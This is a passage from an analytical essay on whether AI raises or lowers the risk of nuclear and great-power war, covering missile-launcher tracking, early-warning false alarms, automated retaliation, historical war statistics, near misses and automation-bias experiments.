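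These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. At the other extreme, a tracking system would work everywhere 95% of the time and fail everywhere the other 5%. Each launcher would still have a 5% chance of surviving, and the average number of survivors would still be five. But there would be a 95% chance that none survived and a 5% chance that all 100 did.

Reality would be somewhere in between, and AI probably makes failures more correlated. An attacker would presumably use much the same software to look for every launcher, so a decoy that fools the software once could fool it everywhere. This makes a perfect strike more likely than the table implies, but a failed one much worse for the attacker. As Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress, nobody can test such a strike on the real target beforehand, so a leader would have to risk the country's survival on the results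 of a simulation.

Winter-Levy reports that most academics think an attacker would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's would devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, disagree because they think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

Missile defence makes damage limitation more plausible. A system that stops 80% of incoming missiles would let through 20 out of 100, and probably more, because a large salvo with decoys could overwhelm it. Against five missiles, it would let one through on average and have a 33% chance of stopping them all. So AI that improves tracking also makes a mediocre missile defence more valuable. But technical analysis cannot show how much damage a leader would accept.

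Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. An intruder would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and a government that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. Some parts of the system, such as command bunkers 700 metres underground, are out of reach.

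Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is less confident that these obstacles will last. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a guest commentary for the online publication AI Frontiers, he accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but he thinks the main obstacle is price. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold for the country that leads in AI, while its rival still paid the old prices. The leader could then afford satellites that search the oceans with radar and lasers, underwater drones to follow what they find, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A $1 million missile is worth buying if the other side needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, but not if the interceptor costs $100,000.

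Pimpale's tenfold figure looks optimistic on his own evidence. He examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research, development and administration make up about half of spending at one and about 70% at the other. If AI did all of this work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of between two and just over three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut the cost of production, which includes materials and welding, by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale does expect savings in production, noting that a device satellites use to work out their orientation can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But his argument depends on the leader gaining a large advantage, which a smaller saving would reduce.

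Much of the disagreement is about pace. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI gives one state an advantage with how fast other states adapt. If the others adapt more slowly, they are vulnerable for a time. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites and have years to respond, but they might not notice better software for analysing data the United States already collects. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think armed forces would still need time to test such a capability and plan around it, though Lalwani says a very rapid jump in AI "could really change the calculus".

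AI could raise the risk of war even if second-strike capabilities survive, because a defender has reason to worry long before an attacker is confident enough to strike. For example, an attacker might strike only if it were 99% sure of disarming the defender, while the defender might start taking precautions at a 5% chance of being disarmed. If the chance were between those two figures, the attacker would hold back, but the defender would still be alarmed enough to take precautions.

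An early RAND study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), concluded that AI could weaken strategic stability by 2040 even if technical progress was modest. It drew on workshops held in 2017 with specialists in nuclear weapons and AI. In passages quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, Geist and Lohn argued that a tracking system is destabilising if rivals merely believe it is capable. They added that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. One possible reason is that the defender still has time to do something drastic.

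States could respond to AI-aided tracking by building decoys, which is expensive but fairly harmless. Winter-Levy is more worried about states making their launchers drive faster, cutting back on communication or letting lower-ranking officers order a launch, because all of these make accidents more likely. Lalwani notes that AI could also help defenders design better deceptions. On balance, AI-aided tracking probably still adds to the risk of war, though how much depends on which precautions governments choose.

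### Whether to believe a warning

Early-warning satellites and radars sometimes report incoming missiles that aren't there. In 1983, a Soviet officer rightly dismissed one such warning of an American attack. AI might reduce such errors. According to Domain-b's *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, Geist and Lohn's study allowed that AI might eventually make fewer mistakes than people and so be stabilising in the long term.

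The effect of fewer false alarms is not obvious. Suppose a warning system checks for missiles repeatedly, and the chance that an attack is under way at any one check is one in a million. The system detects 99% of attacks and, when there is no attack, raises a false alarm once in every 100,000 checks. Over ten million checks, one would expect ten attacks (an unrealistic number, chosen to simplify the arithmetic), of which the system would detect 9.9. One would also expect about 100 false alarms. About 9% of alarms (9.9 out of 109.9) would therefore be real.

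If AI cuts the rate of false alarms to one in 10 million, there is one false alarm instead of 100, and 9.9 out of 10.9 alarms, or 91%, are real. False alarms are then much rarer, but an officer who hears one has good reason to believe it.

The risk of accidental war is the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders respond to one by launching. If a better warning system cuts false alarms by 99%, and leaders used to launch after one in 1,000, the risk falls as long as they now launch after fewer than one in ten. It halves if they launch after one in twenty and rises fivefold if they launch after one in two. The system can raise the risk only if leaders used to launch after fewer than 1% of false alarms. The rate is probably below 1% today, given that no false alarm has yet led to a launch.

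The case for AI is stronger in a crisis. If the chance of an attack at any one check rises to one in a thousand, an alarm from the old system is already 99% likely to be real. Leaders would believe it with or without AI, so the main effect of the better system is to remove 99 of every 100 false alarms. Since a false alarm is most dangerous when leaders already expect an attack, this is a good reason to think that accurate warning is stabilising overall.

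But the warning has to be as accurate as leaders think it is, and this is hard to check. Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated data, because there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10 million, they would need about 30 million realistic checks with no false alarms. If leaders believe that the rate is one in 10 million when it is really one in 100,000, they will get about 100 false alarms in every 10 million checks and think each one is 91% likely to be real. A hostile state could also hack the system or deceive its sensors.

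Horowitz doubts that armed forces would be so careless. They test their systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. Leaders also want to keep control over escalation, so it isn't clear why they would automate early warning completely. But a person can remain in charge and still trust the machine too much.

One safeguard against false alarms is independent confirmation. The United States already wants two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm a missile attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Depp and Scharre asked whether it should also require two algorithms trained on different data. If each algorithm raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks and their errors are unrelated, both will raise one on the same check only once in 100 million. Requiring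 both to agree would lower the detection rate only slightly, from 99% to about 98% if each detects 99% of attacks. But their errors may well be related if engineers train both on similar simulations.

The wording of a warning matters too. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm that detects signs of a missile being fuelled. An analyst who sees the warning "fueling" may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" includes a conclusion that should have been left to the analyst.

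### Less time to decide, or more

AI can also reduce the time leaders have to think, because armed forces want it partly to act faster than an opponent. Horowitz explains how this speed could put pressure on nuclear forces even if they contain no AI. A government that fears losing a conventional war very quickly, or losing its leaders at the start, may adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. Or it may authorise commanders in advance to launch without asking.

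AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes new hypersonic missiles that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors, so the target country detects them later. This could cut the time for verifying an attack and choosing a response from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. Leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first idea anyone suggests, and several of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its first days.

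AI can also give leaders back some of this time. A submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 km in about ten minutes, according to Pimpale. If detecting it, checking the warning and sending out orders take eight minutes, the leader has two minutes to decide. If AI halves those eight minutes, the leader has six. Horowitz thinks the extra time could let leaders reason more carefully and make them less tempted to strike on a false warning. He adds that nuclear war plans already account for conventional defeat, so a fast defeat needn't cause a panicked launch. He is less confident about countries that use the same command systems for conventional and nuclear forces, because a conventional attack could put their nuclear forces at risk.

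Automation can reduce the pressure to launch quickly. Perimeter, a system that the Soviet Union reportedly built in the 1980s, uses sensors to detect nuclear attacks. If the sensors indicate an attack and headquarters stays silent, Perimeter gives a fairly junior officer the authority to launch. Leaders who trust the system can wait to see whether a warning is real, because they expect retaliation to follow even if they are killed. Depp and Scharre acknowledge this advantage but think the risk of an accident is too great.

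Britain gets some of the same reassurance without a machine. Its submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. If this arrangement gives leaders more time, gaining time is a weak reason to automate retaliation.

States might also automate retaliation for aggressive purposes. In a scenario from a War on the Rocks article, Russia invades Estonia or Poland and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. The threat would ordinarily lack credibility, because carrying it out would be suicidal. If a computer were set to carry it out, NATO might take it more seriously.

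Nuclear-armed drones involve a similar trade-off between retaliation and control. Horowitz says that an uncrewed submarine or bomber could stay on patrol for months or longer, which would make retaliation more certain for a country with few weapons. Depp and Scharre object that a government launches a missile only after deciding to attack, but could lose contact with a drone on patrol before making that decision. In 2017, American soldiers lost contact with a small drone in Arizona, and it flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

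### Trust, and confidence in retaliation

Horowitz thinks one can argue logically on both sides of all these disputes, and that "there is not empirical evidence to adjudicate competing claims". In his view, it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how algorithms will affect strategic stability. He therefore offers a theory of when each side is likely to be right. It compares how well a technology works with how well people think it works, and it has three stages:

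1. Overtrust. Enthusiasm runs ahead of performance. People stop looking for the machine's errors and rely on it for judgements that they would make better themselves, which is known as automation bias. Horowitz thinks the danger to strategic stability is greatest at this stage. Armed forces may rely too much on algorithms for early warning, or take more chances in a crisis because they think AI surveillance has given them an advantage.
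2. Undertrust. Disappointment or accidents make people wary, while the technology goes on improving. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones, which probably harmed their army's performance. The nuclear equivalent would be to ignore an algorithm that could have exposed a false warning.
3. Calibration. With experience, people learn what the technology can and can't do, and their trust comes to match its performance. Both kinds of mistake become less likely.

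In the warning example, leaders at the first stage believe the false-alarm rate is one in 10 million when it is one in 100,000. At the second stage, the better system is available to them, but they keep the old one, with its 100 false alarms.

Horowitz doesn't claim that every technology goes through these stages. DVD players, for instance, improved steadily without much hype. He also thinks a little undertrust may be useful in missile warning, as a safeguard against automation bias. Very fast or very slow progress could be fairly safe, because AI that improves quickly may soon be reliable enough to use, and armed forces will probably see that AI that improves slowly isn't ready. The greatest danger comes when a system is impressive enough for them to deploy but still unreliable.

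Horowitz's other main claim is that a state confident of its second-strike capability should be cautious, because it has little to gain from a fast but unreliable system. A state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders may accept more danger of an accident in return for a better chance of retaliating. Horowitz thinks this may help explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting too. Autocrats have an additional motive to automate, because it makes them less dependent on people who might disobey orders or plot a coup.

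If he is right, the disputes about tracking and warning are connected. American progress in finding mobile launchers could lead China or Russia to automate its warning and launch procedures, and an accidental launch might then hit the United States. The theory also implies that a state can make itself safer by not threatening its rival's forces, whereas a policy of damage limitation does threaten them.

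The three-stage theory has two problems. First, it seems to assume that a technology changes slowly enough for people to become familiar with it. If developers keep replacing AI systems with very different ones, users may return to overtrust each time. This is less of a problem for algorithms designed for specific tasks, the only kind Horowitz considers. Second, the theory gives the order of the stages but not their timing. An accident could be a sign of overtrust, and reluctance could be a sign of either undertrust or good judgement, so it would be hard to prove the theory wrong. Horowitz's claim about second-strike capability is easier to test, because researchers can compare how secure and insecure nuclear states use AI. He calls it an empirical question that the coming years will help answer.

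### Will AI start a nuclear war?

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues confidently that political leaders will never let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, even on the last day of a crisis. It argues that voters would punish an elected leader who proposed this, and that autocrats are even less willing to share power. It adds that there are no data from nuclear wars to train such a system on, and that opponents could manipulate its inputs.

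That conclusion has less bearing on whether AI raises or lowers the risk of war than the commentary's title suggests. The same commentary argues that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, because it fuels an arms race, makes misjudgement more likely and leaves less time to decide. Lohn and Geist (2018) had likewise warned in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon.

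A ban on automated launch also leaves open how much influence AI should have over the person who decides. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate. The United States has promised since 2022 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decision. Depp and Scharre asked whether this would allow an officer to pass on an algorithm's recommendation to launch. A president with six minutes to decide might find it hard to reject that recommendation.

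When Scharre and Depp revisited their article in June 2026, they found that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. They also saw modest progress towards agreement on human control, notably in November 2024, when China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. This suggests that AI inside nuclear command systems has had little effect on the risk of war so far. However, the Pentagon's priorities include intelligence analysis, where Winter-Levy thinks a rival might not notice a breakthrough in tracking.

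Geist and Lohn's warning and Winter-Levy and Lalwani's reassurance are compatible. Geist and Lohn worried that states would feel less secure, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani think states will probably still be able to retaliate. Winter-Levy even describes the arms race that might preserve this ability as "very destabilising". Pimpale contradicts Winter-Levy and Lalwani, at least about the 2030s, and who is right depends on how large a lead one country gains and how much cheaper AI makes its weapons.

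Most writing on the subject is pessimistic. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, used a chatbot to search for works published since 2022 and got several hundred hits. After he excluded those giving the American military's views and those about arms control, the prevailing sentiment was negative. This is weak evidence that AI is destabilising. If Horowitz is right that there is no empirical evidence, the pessimists can't have based their view on it, and several hundred works that share the same assumptions about how leaders will behave are not much more informative than one.

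## The historical record of wars, weapons and near misses

Direct evidence about AI is scarce, but there is plenty about war and about earlier technologies that experts expected to cause it. If researchers know how often great powers fight, they might eventually detect AI's effect as a change in that rate. Past warnings about new weapons also matter, because if most of them came true, that would be a reason to believe the warnings about AI.

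### Has great-power war become rarer?

Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past 500 years, which 80,000 Hours converts into a 2% chance of war in any one year. At that rate, the chance of getting through 80 years without a great-power war is about 20%. The world has gone that long since 1945, or more than 70 years if one counts the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other. Scholars disagree about whether this "long peace" reflects a real decline in the risk or just luck.

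The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the decline in war is real. *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature* (Pinker, 2013) points out that Western European countries started about two new wars a year for 600 years and have started none against each other since 1945. Worldwide, the annual death rate from war fell from almost 300 per 100,000 people during the Second World War to less than 1 in the twenty-first century.

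Pinker did not test whether chance could produce such a pattern. Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, called the long peace a statistical illusion, and Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence* that his statistics were "almost completely descriptive". He argues that the peace was not just luck because other changes came with it. States have nearly stopped conquering territory, they conscript fewer people and spend a smaller share of their income on their armed forces, and developed countries no longer plan wars against one another. These changes are good evidence that France and Germany won't fight again, but much weaker evidence about the United States, China and Russia, which do plan for war with each other. Russia has also since tried to annex a large part of Ukraine.

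Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, wanted Pinker to be right but found little evidence that he was. He used records from the Correlates of War project, which scholars started in 1963 to catalogue conflicts since the Napoleonic Wars. He told 80,000 Hours that he relied mainly on armed disputes rather than wars because disputes are much more common. He counted only disputes in which both sides used force, because he accepted Pinker's objection that a warship firing missiles at a country that can't fire back is unlikely to start a war. He then divided the number of disputes by the number of pairs of states that could realistically fight.

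Braumoeller's software split the record at different years and compared the rates before and after each split. It also shuffled the data thousands of times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. He found no long-run decline. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he reports that, leaving aside the world wars, the median rate of new conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. That drop came more than 40 years after the Second World War and the first nuclear weapons, so neither the weapons nor the lessons of the war are an obvious explanation.

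The quadrupling may be partly an artefact of which states the data cover. The Correlates of War list has only twenty-odd states in 1816, almost all of them European, and Europe was then entering an unusually peaceful period. The list gradually grew to cover the whole world, so Braumoeller was partly comparing a peaceful Europe with the whole world. He agreed that the project's rules for what counts as a state are too Eurocentric.

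The count of wars is also disputed. Reiter's *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (2020) lists conflicts after 1945 that the standard data omit, including fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s and the Soviet role in the Korean War. Reiter also noted that the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, arguably excepting Russia's conflict with Ukraine, for the first time since before Napoleon. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years later.

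Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the long peace could be due to chance. He took the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and counted the deadliest quarter, those that killed at least 26,625 people in battle, as large. There was a large war every 6.2 years on average until 1939, and one every 12.8 years after that. Clauset then simulated alternative histories by keeping the dates at which the wars began and giving each war a size drawn at random from the real ones. About 62% of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939, although the underlying risk never changed. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to be distinguishable from chance.

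Clauset infers that the risk of war may have changed since 1945, but not dramatically. That is a fair inference for wars in general, but it does not follow for great-power wars, which occur twice a century and make up only about one in 25 of the wars he counts. He classes both the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s and the Second World War as large wars. The risk of war between great powers could have fallen by 80% and his test would hardly detect it.

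*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, goes further than Clauset, citing work by Cirillo and Taleb for the claim that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. That claim is too strong for great-power wars. If the yearly risk of such a war had dropped from 2% to 0.4% in 1945, the chance of 80 years without one would be about 73%, against 20% if the risk had stayed the same. The long peace therefore favours a drop of this size over no change by about 3.6 to 1. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now be 78% confident that the risk fell, which is a substantial change but not high confidence.

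### How long it would take to notice AI's effect

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose great-power wars occur at random and AI doubles their yearly rate from 2% to 4%. At a yearly rate *r*, the chance of no war in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Dividing this chance at the 2% rate by the chance at the 4% rate shows how strongly *t* years of peace favour "no doubling" over "doubling".

| Years without a great-power war | Chance at 2% a year | Chance at 4% a year | Odds favouring "no doubling" |
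|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 67% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 30 | 55% | 30% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 80 | 20% | 4% | 5 to 1 |
| 150 | 5% | 0.2% | 20 to 1 |

Thirty years of peace would be only weak evidence that AI had not doubled the risk of war. Someone who was 75% sure that it had would still be about 62% sure. Someone who began undecided would need 110 years of peace to be 90% confident that it hadn't, and 150 years to reach odds of 20 to 1. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, which describes Braumoeller's project, also gives 150 years as the time the world would have to go without a major war to establish a trend towards peace.

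A great-power war would not settle the question quickly either. If one broke out in the next 30 years, the odds would favour "doubling" by only 1.1 to 1, because one war in 30 years is not surprising at either rate. It would take six such wars in the same period for the odds to pass 20 to 1.

A stabilising effect would be even harder to detect. If AI halved the annual rate of great-power war from 2% to 1%, it would take about 300 years of peace for the evidence to favour a halving over no change by 20 to 1. These figures also depend on the long-peace debate, because nobody knows what the rate would be without AI. If Pinker is right and it has already fallen to about 0.4%, it would take about 750 years of peace to rule out a doubling at odds of 20 to 1.

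These figures are optimistic because they assume that only AI is changing. Even if the rate did change, people would argue about the cause, as they still do about the drop around 1989. Braumoeller attributes that drop to the end of the Cold War order, which is plausible but hard to prove. AI will also keep changing during the century researchers would need to collect data. Waiting and counting wars therefore can't resolve Garfinkel's doubt, at least not in time to be useful.

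AI could also change how deadly wars are, which would be even harder to detect. The median war between states in Clauset's data killed 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed about 16.6 million, some 2,100 times as many, so an average over a few wars depends mostly on whether they include a giant one. Using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* that a war is about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the next year as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tend to become less deadly, but they found no such tendency in wars between states. If that is right, a technology that slightly raised the chance of escalation each year could add a lot to the expected death toll. However, the evidence for wars between states is thin, with only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars.

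### Smaller disputes

A change in risk can be detected sooner in events that happen more often. Suppose great powers have five armed clashes with each other a year (an invented figure) and would have ten if AI doubled the risk. About two years of data would usually be enough to distinguish the two rates at odds of 20 to 1. Braumoeller used disputes for this reason, and with them he found the drop at the end of the Cold War.

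But clashes matter here mainly because they might become wars, and AI could change both the number of clashes and the chance that each becomes a war. If AI doubled the number of clashes and cut that chance by 60%, there would be 20% fewer wars. A researcher who counted only clashes would conclude that AI was strongly destabilising.

Strategists have long suspected that nuclear weapons can encourage skirmishes, because two states may feel freer to fight on a small scale when they are confident that neither will start an all-out war. Disputes can therefore give early warning that something has changed, but they are an unreliable guide to whether great-power war has become more likely.

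### Near misses and the people who handled them

Near misses are more relevant to this question. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near the North Pole because the northern lights had hidden the stars its pilot was navigating by. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot corrected his course before the fighters met. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to ask whether the flight was a provocation.

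Better technology has made that mistake unlikely, since pilots no longer steer by the stars. 80,000 Hours also thinks that accidents caused by faulty warning systems have become rarer as the systems have improved. AI may continue that improvement, which counts modestly in its favour. But new equipment also fails in new ways, as the next case shows.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He later said that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

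Petrov's case, often cited as proof that a human must stay in the loop, supports having someone there who knows what the machine can't do and has a rough idea of what a real attack would look like. It doesn't show that he prevented a war, because his superiors might also have waited for the radars if he had passed on the warning, and nobody knows what the Soviet leaders would have done. Nor does it show that most people would have doubted the system.

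During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile heading for the battery, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, another misclassification led a battery to shoot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

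Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights, or roughly one in 20,000. The true error rate was higher, because many of those flights were never near a Patriot. The batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so two of their eleven targets, or 18%, were friendly. As with nuclear warning, real attacks were rare enough for even a low error rate to matter.

Petrov's warning system reported an implausible attack, and he had reason to distrust it. The Patriot crews, by contrast, had trained for missile attacks that leave only seconds to respond, and a crew that stopped to doubt the computer could have died if the computer was right. How much a person's judgment adds to an automated warning seems to depend on the time available, what the training rewards and whether there is another source of information. Armed forces control all of these to some extent, so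 the cases are better evidence about how to use AI than about whether it will make war more likely.

Near misses are also a biased sample, because historians would classify one that had led to nuclear war as the cause of the war. Suppose there were 20 serious near misses in the Cold War, each with the same independent chance of starting a war. The world would be nearly certain to survive all 20 if that chance was 0.1%, and would still survive them 5% of the time if it was 14%. Survival therefore does little to narrow this range, and a person's view of how dangerous the Cold War was depends heavily on where in the range they place the chance.

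Secrecy also makes the record of near misses incomplete. The public learned of the 1983 alarm only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and there may be others that no government has disclosed. China has released much less about its history with nuclear weapons than the United States has. An increase in known near misses over the coming decades could mean that AI is causing more of them, that better sensors are catching more of them, or that governments have become more open.

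### Nuclear weapons: a predicted war that didn't come

Counting wars is too slow, but we can also use history to check what people predicted about earlier technologies. Nuclear weapons are the most important case because the predictions were so alarming. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. Pinker recalls that many experts expected the United States and the Soviet Union to fight a third world war, which did not happen.

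Estimates of how nuclear weapons affect conflict have depended heavily on method. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of states and found that two nuclear powers were far less likely to go to war than other pairs, though more likely to have lesser disputes. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, calculated that earlier estimates of this kind implied a risk of war 2.7 million times lower for nuclear pairs, which is implausible. A standard statistical model can produce such estimates when a group contains almost no wars, because nothing stops the estimated risk from falling towards zero. Using methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and others, in wars or in lesser disputes.

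Few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons, so even a large effect could fail to reach statistical significance. A statistically insignificant result therefore isn't evidence that the weapons have no effect. They don't always prevent war, since India and Pakistan fought one in 1999, after both had tested nuclear weapons, although they kept it small.

Other explanations for the long peace also arrived at about the same time as the bomb. Trade grew, democracy spread, and governments founded the United Nations. The great powers had also managed long periods of peace without nuclear weapons. As an article in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune points out, the three longest have all come since 1815, and the earlier two lasted from 1815 to 1854 and from 1871 to 1914. Something other than nuclear deterrence must explain those. (They ended with the Crimean War and the First World War, so a long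 peace is no guarantee of anything.)

The confident predictions of nuclear war were wrong, at least about timing, but that does not show that the people who worried were foolish. Some of them helped bring about the hotlines, treaties and safety devices that may have kept the peace. A warning can look false afterwards because people acted on it, and this could happen with AI too.

### Cyber operations: many attacks, little escalation

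In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The theory behind such fears was that attackers would have the advantage, victims wouldn't know who had attacked them, and governments would have to respond before they understood what was happening. Much of the writing on AI contains similar arguments.

*The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) checked this against known incidents from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had used cyber operations against each other, and most of the operations were limited. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2019) compared the timing of cyberattacks and violence on the ground during the war in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016, and found little sign that either affected the other. Larger attacks have also not led to military retaliation. The United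 States blamed Russia for NotPetya, malicious software that did billions of dollars' worth of damage around the world in 2017, and responded mainly with sanctions.

Cyber operations are the clearest case of a predicted route to war that has so far mattered less than theory implied. There are several possible reasons, with different implications for AI. Such operations may be inherently less provocative than bombs, because they rarely kill anyone and a government can choose to ignore them in public. If so, AI-assisted ones may be tolerable too. Past operations may instead have caused little escalation because they did little damage, in which case AI that makes them much more destructive would remove the reason for restraint. Or great powers may have saved their best cyber weapons for a real war, so the studies cover only what states are willing to do in peacetime.

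Researchers also can't count operations that remain secret. This probably biases the studies less than one might think, since an operation that led to war would be hard to hide. But it means nobody knows how many dangerous moments there have been.

### Armed drones: lower costs on both sides of a decision

The main prediction about drones was that they would make force too easy to use. A leader who can attack without risking a pilot loses one of the best reasons not to attack. In Fearon's terms, drones narrow the bargaining range.

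Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, thought drones mattered much less between states than in campaigns against militants. The drones of the time were slow and easy for a capable air force to shoot down, so they offered little advantage in a war against a country that had one. They could also help keep the peace by letting rivals watch a disputed border.

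Some incidents suggest that drones can make a confrontation easier to defuse. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In 2023 a collision with a Russian fighter brought down an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the two governments limited themselves to protests. By contrast, the Soviet Union's shooting down of a piloted U-2 in 1960 wrecked a summit. Nobody knows how these leaders would have reacted if the type of aircraft had been different, so wargames that vary only this detail are useful.

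A government may also send drones where it wouldn't risk a pilot, and its rival may shoot at them more readily. That would mean more incidents, each less dangerous, so the overall danger could rise or fall. The 2016 conclusions are also dated, because the researchers had small fleets in mind and both armies in Ukraine have since used cheap drones in enormous numbers. But Russia decided to invade before most of this happened, so this use of drones is not evidence that they caused the war.

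### What AI has in common with them

None of the three technologies led to the great-power war that people feared, but that is a weak reason to discount the warnings about AI. All three cases fall within the same long peace. If nuclear deterrence was preventing great-power war throughout, cyber operations and drones had little opportunity to cause one, and we can learn little from their record about what they would do if AI weakened that deterrence. The cases also aren't a random sample of military technologies, because people remember them for the loud predictions experts made about them.

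AI's effect on a war is harder to predict than that of nuclear weapons, which makes the comparison between them less reassuring. If nuclear weapons keep the peace, they do so because everybody can see beforehand that a war would be ruinous. With AI, two governments could easily disagree about who would win.

Cyber operations are a closer match for AI, because they too depend on software that rivals can't easily assess. Their history weakens the argument that secrecy and an advantage for attackers lead quickly to war. It is little help in judging the effects of tracking submarines or mobile missile launchers, because a cyberattack on a company doesn't threaten a state's ability to retaliate.

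The drone cases are directly relevant to AI-controlled uncrewed vehicles, at least while leaders care less about machines than about people. But they have no obvious relevance to AI that advises a general or speeds up a country's research.

Those last uses suggest a different comparison. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that affects most of the economy, so its nearest precedents are probably steam power, electricity and the like. Europe industrialised in the century after 1815, which included two of the three longest periods of peace between the great powers. Yet Pinker finds that great-power wars became steadily more destructive from 1500 to 1945, and the two deadliest came once the great powers could mass-produce weapons and move armies by rail. If AI followed the same pattern, it would make great-power wars rarer but more destructive. But industry arrived together with nationalism,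 mass conscription and new empires, and with only one industrial revolution to study, it is hard to separate their effects on war.

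## Experiments and wargames with people

Real crises rarely differ only in their technology, but experimenters can invent scenarios that do. They give similar groups of people the same problem, randomly vary one detail and compare their responses. Researchers have used this method to study how far people trust a computer's advice and how officers react when a rival shoots down a drone. Nobody can run an experiment on a war between great powers, so these studies test single steps that could lead to one.

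### Errors with an automated aid

Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an officer overlooks a real missile launch that the software didn't detect. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when an officer reports an attack because of a false alarm.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the subjects were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer. The students who had only their instruments did better than those who also had the computer.

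Such aids can also improve people's performance. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a related study, compares performance on the same events with and without an aid. Having the aid caused the errors of omission, but it modestly improved performance on events where the aid made no error. Suppose, with invented figures, that people handle 90% of events correctly on their own. With an aid, they handle 93% correctly when it works and 60% when it fails. The aid then reduces mistakes overall if it fails less than about 9% of the time. In nuclear warning, even a failure rate below that might not be good enough, because one mistaken launch would outweigh any number of small improvements.

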